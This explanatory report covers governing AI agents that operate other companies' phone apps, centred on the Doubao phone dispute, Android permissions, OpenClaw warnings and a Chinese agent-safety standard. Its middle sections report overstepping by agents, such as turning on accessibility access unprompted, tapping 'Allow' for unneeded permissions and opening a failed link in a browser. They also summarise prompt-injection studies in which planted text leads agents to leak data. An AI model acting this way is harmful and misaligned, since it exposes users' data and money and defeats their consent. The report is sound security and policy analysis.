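# Governing AI agents that have operating-system-level control over other companies' apps, in China and elsewhere

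## How an AI agent gets control of other companies' apps

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for its user, rather than only answer questions as a chatbot does. Many agents work inside a single app or website. A system-level agent can see and operate apps made by other companies, because the phone's or computer's operating system allows it to. When its user asks for a taxi or the cheapest pair of headphones, the agent opens the relevant apps and taps through them. The agent provider is the company that supplies the agent and is responsible for how it behaves. A third-party app is one made by neither the agent provider nor the device maker.

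Governing these agents largely means deciding who may let an agent into an app, who may keep it out, and who is responsible for its mistakes. This became urgent in China in December 2025, when ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153, a phone with such an agent in its operating system. Several of the country's largest apps blocked it within days. Phones with system-level agents went on sale to consumers in China in 2026 under a state filing and licensing procedure, but many large apps still do not allow agents to operate them. The European Union, the United States and Singapore have addressed the same problem through competition law, lawsuits and voluntary guidance.

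### The ordinary rule and three ways past it

A phone normally keeps its apps apart. Android, Google's mobile operating system, gives each app its own user ID and runs it in its own process, and the kernel (the core of the system) enforces the separation. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, apps cannot interact with each other by default, and an app that tries to read another's data fails because it lacks the privileges. For example, a taxi app cannot read messages or press buttons in a chat app.

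An assistant that carries out tasks across apps has to get around this, which it can do in three ways. Two of them lead to screen automation, in which the agent operates an app by reading its screen and simulating taps, swipes and typing.

**Accessibility services.** Android lets an app read the screen and act in other apps once the user has switched on its accessibility service in the phone's settings. Android allows this because blind people need software that reads the screen aloud, and people who cannot use their hands need software that taps for them. The user can switch the service off in the same place, and Standard Chartered tells customers with Honor phones how to do this when an app looks risky.

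On paper, then, the user grants the access, but this doesn't always happen in practice. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes a study of six phones with AI agents by the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank. The agents turned on accessibility permissions without notifying users. They could then see bank card passwords and chat logs, and could click, long-press and swipe. Some turned the permission off after the task, but others turned it on to hail a car through Didi, a ride-hailing app, and left it on. An ordinary downloaded app cannot turn on this permission itself, so these agents presumably used privileges granted by the phone makers.

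An app company can detect this route up to a point, since Android lets an app check which accessibility services are running. But one of these services may be a blind customer's screen reader, so a company that blocks every phone with an active service will lock out the people who most need accessibility services.

**System permissions.** The Android Open Source Project's list of permissions defines INJECT_EVENTS as the right to send key presses and touches to any window on the device. An app without it can send them only to its own windows. The list marks the permission as not for third-party applications and gives it the protection level "signature", so Android grants it only to software with the same signature as the system, without prompting the user. The device maker normally holds the signing key, so an agent provider that wants the permission has to make a deal with a phone maker.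 A later code change, Jimmy's *Add INJECT_KEY_EVENTS permission*, left INJECT_EVENTS at that level and added a permission for key presses only, which is also open to privileged apps without the system's signature.

INJECT_EVENTS covers only input, though press reports often say it also lets an app read the screen. Reading the screen requires a separate right, which Android also tightly restricts. Since Android 10, only apps with signature-level permission can capture the screen silently, according to the Android Open Source Project's *受限的屏幕读取*. Any other app must ask the user in a dialog every time. A phone maker can grant an agent both rights at once by signing it into the system.

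Sacks writes that the agent's clicks are indistinguishable from a human user's, and that banks in China could not tell them apart. This seems right for a single tap. An app company may still recognise the phone model or detect that the assistant's software is running, and the events of December 2025 suggest that several did. But a company cannot easily accept the owner's taps while refusing the agent's, so it has to either serve the phone or block it entirely.

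**Agent-app interfaces.** The app company grants access by publishing a set of functions, such as getting a fare or booking a car, which the agent calls instead of using the screen. It receives what the functions return and can do only what they offer. Because the calls arrive through a separate channel, the company can tell that they come from software, and can limit or refuse them without affecting its human customers.

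Wu Tongning of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, told a forum that interfaces are better for security and for tracing responsibility, while screen automation is better suited to places where few apps offer interfaces (马, 2026, *“端侧智能体”将走向何方*, Global Times). Few apps in China offer them. Sacks notes that the mapping app Gaode has adopted a common standard for agent connections, but Meituan, which handles restaurant bookings and tickets, has not opened up to agents. An agent that relies only on interfaces can therefore find a restaurant but fail to book a table. On Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones, the agent mainly uses interfaces from the 200 leading apps, and Samsung is developing screen automation as a fallback.

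### One request, step by step

Suppose the owner of an M153 says "order me a ride". Li Liang, a vice-president of ByteDance's video app Douyin, used the same errand to defend the company's assistant. It draws on the phone's location, a ride-hailing app, a map, traffic data and a means of payment, as 心月 (2025), in *字节跳动李亮:AI手机助手的本质是机主授权*, reported. Through screen automation it would run roughly like this:

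1. The user wakes the assistant with a voice command, a side button or a pair of ByteDance's headphones.
2. The language model turns the sentence into a plan: open the ride-hailing app, enter the destination, pick a car, confirm.
3. The assistant opens the app, captures an image of the screen and sends it to the agent provider's servers.
4. The model finds the destination box in the image and returns an action, such as a tap at that spot.
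5. Software on the phone injects the tap, and the ride-hailing app receives it as it would receive a finger's.
6. The screen changes, the assistant captures it again, and the cycle repeats until the fare and the payment button appear.
7. The assistant stops and leaves the payment to the user.

The description of the last step comes from ByteDance, which promised in Caixin Global's *ByteDance in Talks With Smartphone Makers to Embed AI Assistant* that sensitive steps such as final payments would need manual confirmation. Sacks's account of the uploads relies on an industry expert who told a Chinese newspaper that the phone sends an image for each step of a task that needs planning, and that the servers don't store the images or use them for training.

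The ride-hailing company does not have to do any work or agree to anything for this sequence to run, which is the method's main practical appeal. The agent can try an app it has never used, much as a person could. Dai Guohao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University told the Global Times forum that it was like having someone else watch the interface and operate the device.

How the M153 captures images of the screen is disputed. BestHub's *Inside the AI Phone* relays an analysis by a Chinese video creator, who found the INJECT_EVENTS permission in one of the phone's software packages and concluded that the assistant took raw images straight from the graphics memory. Some videos also claimed that it could read protected content such as a bank's on-screen keyboard. ByteDance replied on 13 December, in a statement that appears in GMT8 Press' *Tofu Pocket Mobile Assistant* (2025), that the assistant used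 Android's normal screenshot function and obeyed the tag that apps use to mark a screen as secure. If ByteDance's own account is correct, app companies could at least protect their most sensitive screens by blanking them out.

### Five parties to one taxi ride

The user wants to get a car without tapping through several screens. The agent provider wants people to start their errands with its assistant, so it needs access to as many apps as possible. The device maker holds the signing key and wants to give people a reason to buy its phone. The operating system's owner (Google, for Android) writes the permission rules. The app company wants to know who is using its service and to keep customers in its own app.

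One company can have several of these roles. Apple makes both the iPhone and its operating system. In China the state blocks Google's services, so phone makers build their own layer of software on the open-source version of Android. This gives them much of the power that an operating-system owner has elsewhere.

ZTE developed the M153's underlying operating system and ByteDance developed the software that the user deals with, according to an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint cited in *豆包挖穿了谁的“护城河”* (2025). The owner signs in to the phone with an account for Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant, rather than a ZTE account. ZTE agreed to the arrangement and passed its own system permissions to ByteDance, which asked each user to agree as well, but nobody asked the app companies. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, told the university that he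 was surprised by ZTE's decision to pass on its permissions and by how quickly a full blockade followed.

### The Doubao phone in December 2025

The M153 went on sale on 1 December 2025 for 3,499 yuan, about $495. Although it was an engineering prototype with a technology preview of the Doubao phone assistant, meant for developers and people in the industry, it sold out at once. Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025) describes the official demonstration, in which the assistant compared prices across shopping apps and booked restaurants. The assistant could work in the shopping apps Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo, the lifestyle apps Dianping and Xiaohongshu, and the travel service Trip.com. It could also answer messages in WeChat, Tencent's app for chat, payments and much else.

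WeChat was the first to go. Zhitong Finance (2025) dates the earliest complaints to the evening of 2 December: after the assistant had operated WeChat, the app logged users out with a message about an abnormal login environment. By 4 December the apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank were telling customers to turn the assistant off before going any further. Two days later came reports of blocked logins at four Alibaba apps, which Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025) lists as Taobao, Taobao Flash, the second-hand market Idle Fish and the ticket seller Damai. Alibaba's payment app Alipay and Tencent's game Honor of Kings had joined them by the time of Caixin Global's report on 19 December. (Sacks has WeChat following Taobao, but the dated reports run the other way.)

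Tencent denied having done anything in particular and said that users might have set off security controls that were already in place (Lv, Li and Zheng, *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*). This is quite possible, because automatic controls against fraud and bots look for unusual behaviour, and a phone that operates itself is unusual. But a company can leave an existing control in place because it is content with the result, so we can't infer much about Tencent's motive from the reply.

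ByteDance argued that users had consented. The Doubao team confirmed that the assistant used INJECT_EVENTS, denied any hacking, and pointed out that users had to authorise the assistant before it could operate the phone. The assistant would not make payments or pass identity checks for them. Li Liang argued more broadly that the assistant does not breach privacy when the phone's owner has given it permission. Liu Xiaochun, a law scholar at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, more cautiously told China Daily (2025) that an agent's access to an app is a lawful expression of the user's intent if the user has explicitly authorised it and the handling of personal information follows the rules.

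Whatever the merits of that argument, ByteDance gave ground. It first disabled the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. On 5 December it announced wider limits:

- It would restrict the use of the assistant to collect points and rewards in apps.
- It would suspend the assistant's operation of banking and online payment apps. PANews' *Doubao Mobile issued a statement regarding adjustments to its AI-powered phone operation* (2025) carries the company's explanation that this was a precaution, since sensitive steps already needed the user's authorisation.
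- It would suspend the assistant in some competitive games, for the sake of fairness.

The list did not include ordinary shopping. ByteDance made concessions where an app company could point to stolen money or cheating, but kept price comparison, where the harm to the app company was mainly commercial. The September 2026 consumer version had a longer list of apps that the assistant would not operate.

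### Security and traffic

Was the blockade about security or about business? Both, and the mixture varied from one app to another.

The banks had the clearest security case, because a bank that cannot tell whether a customer or a program is using its app cannot easily detect a thief's program. Where the data went was also a concern. Sacks describes a viral video in which a user found a bank balance visible on other devices signed in to the same Doubao account. One video, since removed, is thin evidence of a leak, and mirroring a screen is different from using its contents as training data. But the video does show that what the agent saw could travel beyond the phone running the banking app.

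The shopping apps also stood to lose revenue, because they make money when people browse, see advertisements and buy things they had not planned to buy. An agent that compares prices in three shops and reports the cheapest lets its user skip the browsing. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said that the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Varakantham expected agents to cut into advertising revenue, and suggested that apps might charge for interfaces or share revenue with the agents. The app companies also had reason to distrust ByteDance as an intermediary, because it runs its own shopping business inside Douyin, and an assistant that receives the request first can influence which shop gets the order.

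Tencent's record makes it hard to separate its concern for privacy from its interest in holding off competitors. Caixin Global reports that in 2017 the company reported Huawei to regulators over a phone that suggested restaurants based on WeChat conversations, and that in 2020 it blocked links from Alibaba's and ByteDance's work apps. Tencent cited privacy in both cases, and both involved large technology companies competing for the same users. The privacy complaint about the Huawei phone was reasonable, but it also suited Tencent's commercial interests.

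ByteDance had approached several other phone makers, but most declined to give Doubao the deep access it needed because they were concerned about data security and competed with ByteDance. They had a lot to protect, since the built-in assistants of China's six largest phone makers had 535 million users in September 2025, compared with 287 million for stand-alone AI apps. ZTE had much less to lose by giving Doubao this access, as its share of the smartphone market had dropped to 1.5% by 2019.

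## What can go wrong when an agent operates apps through the screen

Rules for system-level agents try to reduce four risks, each with its own cause:

- The agent sees everything on the screen, including other people's data, because it works from an image of the whole screen.
- Someone can plant text that the agent obeys (prompt injection), because the language model reads its user's request and the words on the screen together and cannot reliably tell which of them are orders.
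- The agent does something its user did not want, because it misreads a screen, loses track of the task or takes a step that nobody asked for.
- Banks and other app companies lose part of their protection against fraud, because their checks cannot separate the agent's taps from the owner's.

Researchers have measured prompt injection far more thoroughly than the other three, so most of the numbers concern it.

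### Everything on the screen

An agent that works from screenshots captures everything on the screen, even for a small task. If a message appears at the top of the screen while the agent is booking a train ticket, the screenshot will include it. *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University security analysis of the Doubao assistant, argues that this breaks the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires.

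Some of the data an agent sees on the screen belongs to people who haven't consented to its use. Sacks raises the case of bystanders whose data is in shared chats and files. The phone's owner can consent to uploading their own bank balance, but a friend whose medical report is in the chat hasn't been asked.

App companies can blank out sensitive screens by marking them as secure, but not all of them do, according to an analysis of the Doubao phone by the security research group DARKNAVY, summarized in Positive Technologies' *AI‑powered smartphone* (2026). Private details can therefore still reach the agent provider's servers.

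An agent can also keep its access after it finishes a task. Some assistants in the Nanfang institute's study left their accessibility permission on. Sacks doesn't name the phones, so the finding can't be tied to a particular maker. Privacy experts told the institute that users should be notified before the permission comes on and have a switch to monitor and control it, but the institute found the situation on the phones "rather chaotic".

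Legal Daily reporters found similar inconsistency in March 2025. Han Dandong (2025) reported in *便捷背后存在信息泄露风险* that some assistants asked the user to turn on the accessibility service, some had it on by default, and some offered no way to turn it off. An assistant in the last group can read the screen at any time, even when the user hasn't given it a task.

### Text that the agent takes for an order

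An attacker can mislead an agent without any special access to the phone, by putting misleading text in ordinary content such as a product description or a comment. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hijacking JARVIS* with software that changed such text inside real apps while an agent was working, and recorded whether the agent then took the wrong action. The hand-written attacks misled seven agents 28.8% of the time on average. A later version of the study, *Mobile GUI Agents under Real-world Threats* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), tested open-source and commercial agents on 122 tasks instead of 58. The planted text misled them 42.0% of the time in live tasks and 36.1% of the time on a fixed set of more than 3,000 scenarios. The tests changed between versions, so the higher rates don't show that agents got worse.

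*MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) planted instructions in emails, web pages, social posts, stored files and the output of software tools. It ran six agents through 142 tasks in 13 Android apps and judged the outcome mostly by the phone's final state, such as whether an email had gone to the attacker's address. Attacks succeeded, at least in part, between 40.4% and 66.9% of the time.

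Gemini 3 Pro, a large general model, had the highest rate, and MAI-UI-8B, a small model specialised in operating screens, had the lowest. This doesn't make the small model a safer choice. It never reached the planted text in 53 of the 142 tasks, compared with 12 for Gemini, and Chen and colleagues left those runs out of the rate. An agent that often gets lost will also get lost while carrying out an attacker's instructions, but this accidental protection will disappear as agents become more capable.

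Fixed tests can also make agents look safer than they are. *MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 83 attack cases in 12 apps. Attack texts adapted from earlier benchmarks worked 6.8% of the time against an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When software revised the texts in response to what the agent did, the rate rose to 85.1%. The researchers could watch the agent's runs, which an attacker cannot do on a stranger's phone, but an attacker can buy the same kind of phone and practise on it.

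The largest of these tests was about data moving between apps. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Asked for My Data?*, wrote rogue apps that did an ordinary job, such as reporting the status of a request, but required an unrelated piece of the user's data first. They combined nine open-source phone agents with five language models on Android, iOS and Huawei's HarmonyOS. In 14,650 trials, the rogue app got the data, or lasting permission to read it, 94.44% of the time. In one case study, the agent opened Alipay, read the details of a payment and typed them into the rogue app.

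The phones' own protections worked as designed. The rogue apps never broke into another app's storage, because the agent transferred the data or granted the permission itself. Four malware scanners flagged none of the 83 rogue apps, which contained only ordinary forms, permission requests and sharing functions.

Wu and colleagues then tried several defences on one of the agents, Open-AutoGLM:

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded |
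|---|---|
| None | 94.22% |
| General security principles in the agent's standing instructions | 93.49% |
| A check that each action fits the user's task | 73.49% |
| A check on permitted data flows | 65.78% |
| An explicit ban in the user's request on taking personal data from other apps or granting permissions | 50.12% |

The explicit ban cut the share of cases in which the agent granted the rogue app a permission from 94.71% to 14.71%, but the agent still read and retyped data in 76.36% of the cases that called for it. A permission dialog is a recognisable warning, while reading and typing are routine for the agent. Rules that require confirmation only at formal permission requests would miss most of this copying.

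ByteDance says its assistant respects screens marked as secure. In a separate test with nine agents and one model, this marking stopped every attack on HarmonyOS and cut their success rate on Android from 100% to 44.44%, but it made no difference on the iPhone. Some agents could get the same content in another way.

These results may not fully apply to the phones on sale. The nine agents were open-source projects, and two of the five models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, came from their makers' cheaper lines. A commercial provider can add defences on its servers. The user must also have installed the rogue app and sent the agent into it. All of these rates describe what happens once an agent has met an attack, and none estimates how often an ordinary user's agent will meet one.

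Zou and colleagues give two figures for how often attacks on the Doubao assistant succeeded in a set of high-risk tasks, about 40% and over 50%, so the rate is only approximate. They were also comparing the assistant with Aura, their own design. In *When AI starts to take actions*, Shi, a researcher at DARKNAVY, reports steering a phone agent into giving access to messages, media and its stored memory despite its safeguards. One technique still worked in February 2026, after the provider had strengthened its defences. Shi found that tighter defences made the agent less useful, which gives a provider a commercial reason not to choose the safest setting.

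### Mistakes without an attacker

Agents also fail when nobody is trying to mislead them. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-source agents on the same 116 tasks under clean conditions and with everyday disturbances such as pop-ups, larger text, a rotated screen or a slow response. The disturbances cut the agents' success rates by 13 to 36 percentage points. Changes to the screen's appearance lowered success most consistently, because agents kept tapping where a button would normally have been. Some agents closed a pop-up correctly and then lost track of the task.

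The models handled delayed or lost taps best, because they just tapped again. A repeated tap is harmless on a menu but could place the same order twice. These models were fairly small, and the larger ones behind commercial assistants probably do better. However, the Doubao assistant completed only about 75% of low-risk tasks in tests by Zou and colleagues.

Those tests also show how an agent can exceed its instructions. Asked to check a recent email, the assistant tapped a link in it without examining the address. When the link failed to open in the mail app, the assistant copied the address into a browser and opened it there. In another test it opened counterfeit versions of WeChat and Gmail, because it recognised apps by their names and icons and did not check the developer's signature. A person can make both mistakes, but may hesitate when a link fails.

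DARKNAVY also described errors caused by timing. If the screen changes between the agent's screenshot and its tap, the tap may land on the wrong button. An attacker or just a badly timed advertisement could cause this.

### Fraud checks that cannot tell who is tapping

Banks look for automated behaviour because thieves use automation. Yang Zijiang, a Beijing lawyer, told Han that before phone assistants, accessibility services were used mainly for helping disabled people and for malware. The malware typically poses as a normal app and persuades the user to turn on the service. It then records the payment password, waits until the phone is idle, opens the wallet app and transfers the money.

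An assistant paying a bill can look much like malware to a bank's software. Zou and colleagues point out that phones have no standard way for an agent to prove to an app what it is, so an app company that relaxes its defences to admit the assistant also helps malware. Some apps made users of the Doubao phone solve puzzles to prove they were human.

The argument is convincing, but it is based on how the checks work, not on a measured increase in fraud. A bank that could reliably identify an agent could reduce the risk by setting separate limits for it.

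### OpenClaw on personal computers

OpenClaw is an open-source agent, released in November 2025, that runs on its user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. It can run system commands, browse the web and control desktop programs. The user installs it and grants it access, without a device maker signing it into the operating system. According to Xiamen University Tan Kah Kee College's *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示*, that access includes all files, passwords and the browser's history and cookies.

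The college reported that by 28 February 2026 researchers had disclosed at least 110 vulnerabilities in the agent, and that anyone could download working attack code for three of them. The Western Australian government's security centre (WASOC) warned in *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026) that the most serious kind allowed a malicious website to take over the agent without the user doing anything. The centre had received no reports of such attacks on the state government's networks.

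Many owners had also left their agents reachable from the public internet. The security firm SecurityScorecard counted more than 135,000 such installations in February, and Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* gives a later figure of over 340,000. An exposed installation has not necessarily been broken into, so these counts measure carelessness better than harm. The university's document also warns that strangers who charge a fee to install the program may leave a back door behind.

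Chinese authorities responded with a series of warnings in March 2026. On 10 March, the national cyber emergency centre warned that OpenClaw had weak default settings and that the program, with excessive system privileges, could lead to stolen credentials, accidental deletion of data and malicious plugins (TechNode, *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw*, 2026). The next day, the industry ministry's vulnerability database issued "six dos and six don'ts" (Caixin, *Tech Brief (March 12)*, 2026).

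The database's full recommendations list the dangers by type of use. In an office, an infected agent could spread an attack through the internal network. In financial trading, false entries in the agent's memory could cause wrong trades, and an agent without an emergency stop could keep placing orders. The database advised organisations to forbid unapproved OpenClaw installations on internal networks, withhold administrator rights, and require a person to confirm before the agent deletes files, sends data or changes system settings. The recommendations did not ban the software.

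China's industrial information security centre warned factories that OpenClaw on a control computer might ignore an operator's legitimate commands and issue faulty ones, stopping production or damaging equipment, according to Huanqiu's *国家工业信息安全发展研究中心发布关于工业领域OpenClaw应用的风险预警通报*. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) describes further guidelines that the emergency centre and an industry association issued on 22 March for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) similarly warns of serious risks, while acknowledging real gains in productivity.

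### What deep access adds

OpenClaw is vulnerable to prompt injection and can destroy its user's files, even though it has no phone maker's signature and no INJECT_EVENTS permission. Any agent that reads outside text and acts on it has both problems. Agent-app interfaces don't remove these problems, because the replies an agent receives through an interface can contain planted instructions, as some of the replies used by Chen and colleagues did.

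Exposure of the whole screen is a narrower risk because it arises only with agents that read the screen, whether through an accessibility service or a system permission. An agent that uses only programming interfaces avoids it. Similarly, the difficulty with fraud checks comes from simulated taps, however the agent sends them.

*From Assistants to Adversaries* (2025) analyses phone makers' assistants, independent agents and open frameworks. It sorts 11 points of attack by the ability they exploit: reasoning in language, operating the screen, or executing commands at system level. Only the last group depends on deep access. Wu and colleagues' results fit this division. Their open-source agents were not part of the operating system, but the ability to carry information from one app to another was enough for them to leak data at very high rates.

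Deep access mainly makes a successful attack worse. The Doubao assistant's privileges, for example, let it install apps, according to DARKNAVY. A system-level agent also comes with the phone, so a flaw in it affects every owner of that model, including those who would never have installed an agent. Legal Daily found that some phones provide no way to turn the agent off, which leaves a worried owner with few options.

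### Whether app companies overstate the danger

Defenders of the Doubao phone replied that app companies were citing security to protect their business. Some of the sharpest critics of phone assistants partly agree. Yang, the lawyer who warned about stolen passwords, and Zou and colleagues both acknowledge that agents threaten the apps' advertising income.

The danger is still real. The measurements come from universities and research institutes, not from the companies that blocked the phone. Huawei employees helped write *MobileProbe*, and Xiaomi employees helped write *Hijacking JARVIS*. Both companies sell phones with their own assistants, so they have little to gain from making such assistants look unsafe.

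The tests support the banks' security argument and show that it also applies to chat apps, since the rogue apps obtained payment records, messages and contacts. They give weaker support to a shopping app that refuses to allow price comparison, though a dishonest seller could still write a product description that steers the agent towards a bad purchase.

Harm outside the laboratory is much less well documented. The OECD's *ByteDance AI Smartphone Triggers App Restrictions and User Harms in China* (2025), an entry in its database of AI incidents, lists account suspensions, app crashes and privacy concerns. The app companies' own controls caused the suspensions. This leaves the size of the danger uncertain, though the controls may still be justified, because effective controls prevent the thefts that would show they were needed.

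An app company can mark its sensitive screens as secure, which makes them blank in screenshots, without any agreement with the agent provider. A company that hasn't done this is in a poor position to complain about agents seeing those screens, and its sincerity is open to doubt. A bank that has done it can still reasonably refuse the agent, because blank screenshots don't help its fraud checks tell the agent from a thief.

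## Permission rules and certification for agents

Phones already use permissions to limit what programs can do, and most proposals for controlling agents start with them. A permission lets one program do one kind of thing, such as use the camera or read the contacts. How much control the user has depends on how the system handles each stage of the permission's lifecycle.

A ride-hailing app that needs the phone's location must request permission. Since Android 6, it does so while running, when the user can see what the request is for. The user grants or refuses it. A grant has a scope (the location, but not the contacts) and may have an expiry. On Android 9 and earlier, a user's answer about location stayed in force indefinitely, and Android 10 introduced a choice of three settings, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Android 权限*. For serious actions, the phone or the app can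 also ask for confirmation when the program uses a permission it already holds. The user can later revoke the permission in the settings.

### Why standing permissions suit agents badly

A ride-hailing app does much the same thing every day, so its user can set its permissions once. An agent may book a taxi in the morning and sort its user's email in the afternoon. If its permissions are permanent, it must always have every permission that any of its tasks might need.

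*Who Grants the Agent Power?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can exploit permissions that an agent has but doesn't need for the task at hand. A user asks the agent to register an account for an app and fetch the verification code from email. The agent only needs to read one message, but it can also send email because other tasks require it. The message with the code contains a planted instruction to forward all emails from the user's bank to a stranger, and the agent does so. This breaks no permission rule, since the user allowed the agent to read and send email.

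The usual remedy is least privilege for each task, which means giving an agent only the permissions that task requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces this principle to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. Companies settled for assigning staff permissions by job role because they could not reissue an employee's access for every task. But an agent receives its task as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions each time.

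A phone could instead ask the user for each permission when the agent needs it. This is easier to build, but people who see too many requests stop reading them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that malicious add-ons can exploit this approval fatigue and users' tendency to grant more than they should. Few existing agents offer fine-grained permissions. One of them, IronClaw, has only four for the tools it runs in isolation.

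An agent that can tap the screen can also respond to permission prompts itself. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) examines agents that tap "Allow" to get a task done, even when an ordinary app asks for more access than the task requires. These agents lack what the paper calls "permission literacy", the ability to tell whether a request is necessary for the task and to refuse or defer it if not. No attacker is involved in these cases, though Wu and colleagues' rogue apps exploited the same habit.

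A permission dialog is supposed to show that a person agreed to something. If software can press the button, the phone's record of consent no longer proves that a person did. Having the operating system accept only a physical touch on such dialogs would be more reliable than teaching agents better judgement, though that would also help.

### How Android and OpenHarmony reserve powerful permissions

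Ordinary apps can't get INJECT_EVENTS or most of the other permissions that make an agent system-level. On Android, the device maker must list certain powerful permissions, called privileged permissions, in the phone's system files. Since Android 9, a phone won't start if one is missing from the list. Android 15 extended the listing requirement to signature permissions requested by non-system apps or newly requested by updates to system apps.

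The Android 15 rule matters for agents because providers update them often. An assistant that shipped with few permissions can't gain a signature permission in a later update unless the device maker has listed that permission for it. The list also records what the maker has granted, and an auditor could ask to see it.

The Android Open Source Project's documentation is less clear about access to the screen. Its overview states that since Android 10 an app needs both a signature permission and the user's consent to access the screen's contents. Its page on screen reading states that an app can capture the screen silently with the signature permission alone. If the overview's rule applied in practice, a phone maker could not let an agent capture the screen silently just by signing it.

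OpenHarmony, the open-source counterpart of Huawei's HarmonyOS, sorts apps into three levels: normal, system_basic and system_core. OpenHarmony's *system_grant Permissions Available for System Applications via ACL* lists permissions that are closed to normal apps. The permissions to take screenshots, query the elements that accessibility software reads, and install other apps all require system_core, the highest level. The system grants these permissions itself instead of asking the user. An app below the required level can apply for a particular permission through an access control list.

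Both systems control who holds a powerful permission much better than what the holder does with it. Zou and colleagues found, for example, that the Doubao assistant's automation component held INJECT_EVENTS, the right to read the screen's image memory, and the right to capture screens that apps have marked as secure. Yet when they opened a protected page, the assistant's screenshot failed. ByteDance therefore seems to have kept its promise to respect the secure marking in that test, but its compliance appears to depend on how it wrote its software, since the component had permission to capture the page.

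### A Chinese standard for agents' behavior

The China Software Industry Association published rules for how an agent should use its permissions two months before the Doubao phone went on sale. *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025), numbered T/SIA065-2025, took effect on 10 October 2025. It is a group standard, meaning a voluntary one issued by an industry association rather than the state. Universities, software companies and regional software associations drafted it. None of the big phone makers or app companies is listed as a drafter, so they may feel less bound by it.

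The standard covers agents on phones, computers and wearable devices that work with third-party apps to complete tasks. Its rules follow the life of a permission closely:

- Before the user switches the agent on, it must explain what it can do, which system permissions it wants and how it will handle personal data, and obtain the user's consent. It must ask again if a task requires new personal data, a wider scope or another system permission.
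- It may request only the minimum permissions that the task requires, and the user must expressly agree to them. It has to work within the phone's existing permission system.
- A permission belongs to one device and one account together. An agent can't assume that consent given on a phone also covers the owner's tablet, or that it covers a second person who signs in to the same phone.
- The user can view, change or withdraw permissions on a settings page, and withdrawing one must not disrupt unrelated functions.
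- The user can change or stop the agent's actions and take over by hand. The agent also keeps a record of instructions and actions for the user to review.

These clauses would rule out several practices that reporters and researchers found on Chinese phones, such as accessibility access that comes on without notice or has no off switch. (A further clause, on whether apps may demand their own consent, belongs to a separate dispute.)

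The standard divides risky actions into two groups and gives examples in two annexes. An agent should not carry out actions that affect the user's property or personal safety. For sensitive actions, it must show a reminder and let the user stop it at any time.

| | Annex A: the agent should not perform | Annex B: the agent must warn |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Payments, including those without a password; transfers; digital red envelopes; trading in shares, funds or futures; loans | Placing orders without paying: shopping, rides, flights and hotels |
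| Accounts and agreements | Closing an account, changing a password, authorizing a third party, giving the user's consent, signing electronically | |
| Data | Factory reset, emptying the recycle bin, permanent deletion | Reading the screen, location, photos, contacts, messages, files or health data; learning the user's habits in apps |
| Communication | | Sending messages and emails, posting comments |
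| Home and car | Unlocking doors, safes and vehicles | Controlling lights, air conditioning, kitchen appliances or car seats |
| Health | | Monitoring weight, blood pressure or sleep |

Both annexes are informative, so their entries illustrate the rules and aren't a complete list. A provider isn't exempt from the rule about property just because the annexes don't name its new payment feature.

### Ordering and paying for a ride

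Suppose a user of an agent that follows the standard says "get me a car to the station".

1. The user has already agreed to the agent's permissions on this phone and account, so the agent doesn't need to ask about them again unless the task requires something new.
2. The agent reads the phone's location and the screen. Both are in Annex B, so it has to warn the user.
3. The ride-hailing app shows revised terms of service or asks for access to the microphone. Giving the user's consent or authorization is in Annex A. The agent must stop and let the user answer.
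4. The agent enters the destination and picks the kind of car the user normally chooses. Recording such habits is in Annex B and calls for a warning.
5. It taps the button that books the car. Annex B names ride-hailing among the orders that need a warning, as long as no payment is involved.
6. The app asks for payment. The agent must stop, and the user pays.

For the warning at step 5, the standard calls only for an on-screen reminder and a way to stop the agent. The agent doesn't have to wait for the user's approval. It could display "Booking your car" and carry on, and a user who wasn't paying attention might not notice that the car was going to the wrong address.

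Automatic payment makes the boundary between steps 5 and 6 less clear. If the user has set the app to charge a stored account after each trip, there is no payment button for the agent to avoid, and tapping "book" effectively commits the money. Annex A includes payments without a password, so a strict reading would stop the agent at the booking. But Annex B specifically allows the agent to order rides, and the app makes the charge later. The wording favors the lenient reading, which lets the agent book, but a provider could find that reading hard to defend after an expensive mistake.

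The requirement to warn users about screen reading is also hard to apply. An agent that works by screen automation reads the screen at every step, so a literal interpretation would require continuous warnings. Under the same standard, agents should not disturb users with overly frequent notices. One warning at the start of each task would be a sensible compromise, but it would have to cover everything that later appears on the screen.

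The ban in Annex A has a clear advantage over confirmation because it doesn't depend on the user paying attention. Some of it already matches practice, since Zou and colleagues saw the Doubao assistant refuse to transfer money or delete email. But the ban does little about data theft, because an agent can read a payment record and type it into another app without making a payment. For that risk, the standard mostly provides a warning and a general duty to stay within what the user authorized.

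### AgentSentry: permissions that last for one task

Cai and colleagues built a prototype called AgentSentry to enforce that duty in software. It sits between the agent and the phone and checks each action before it happens.

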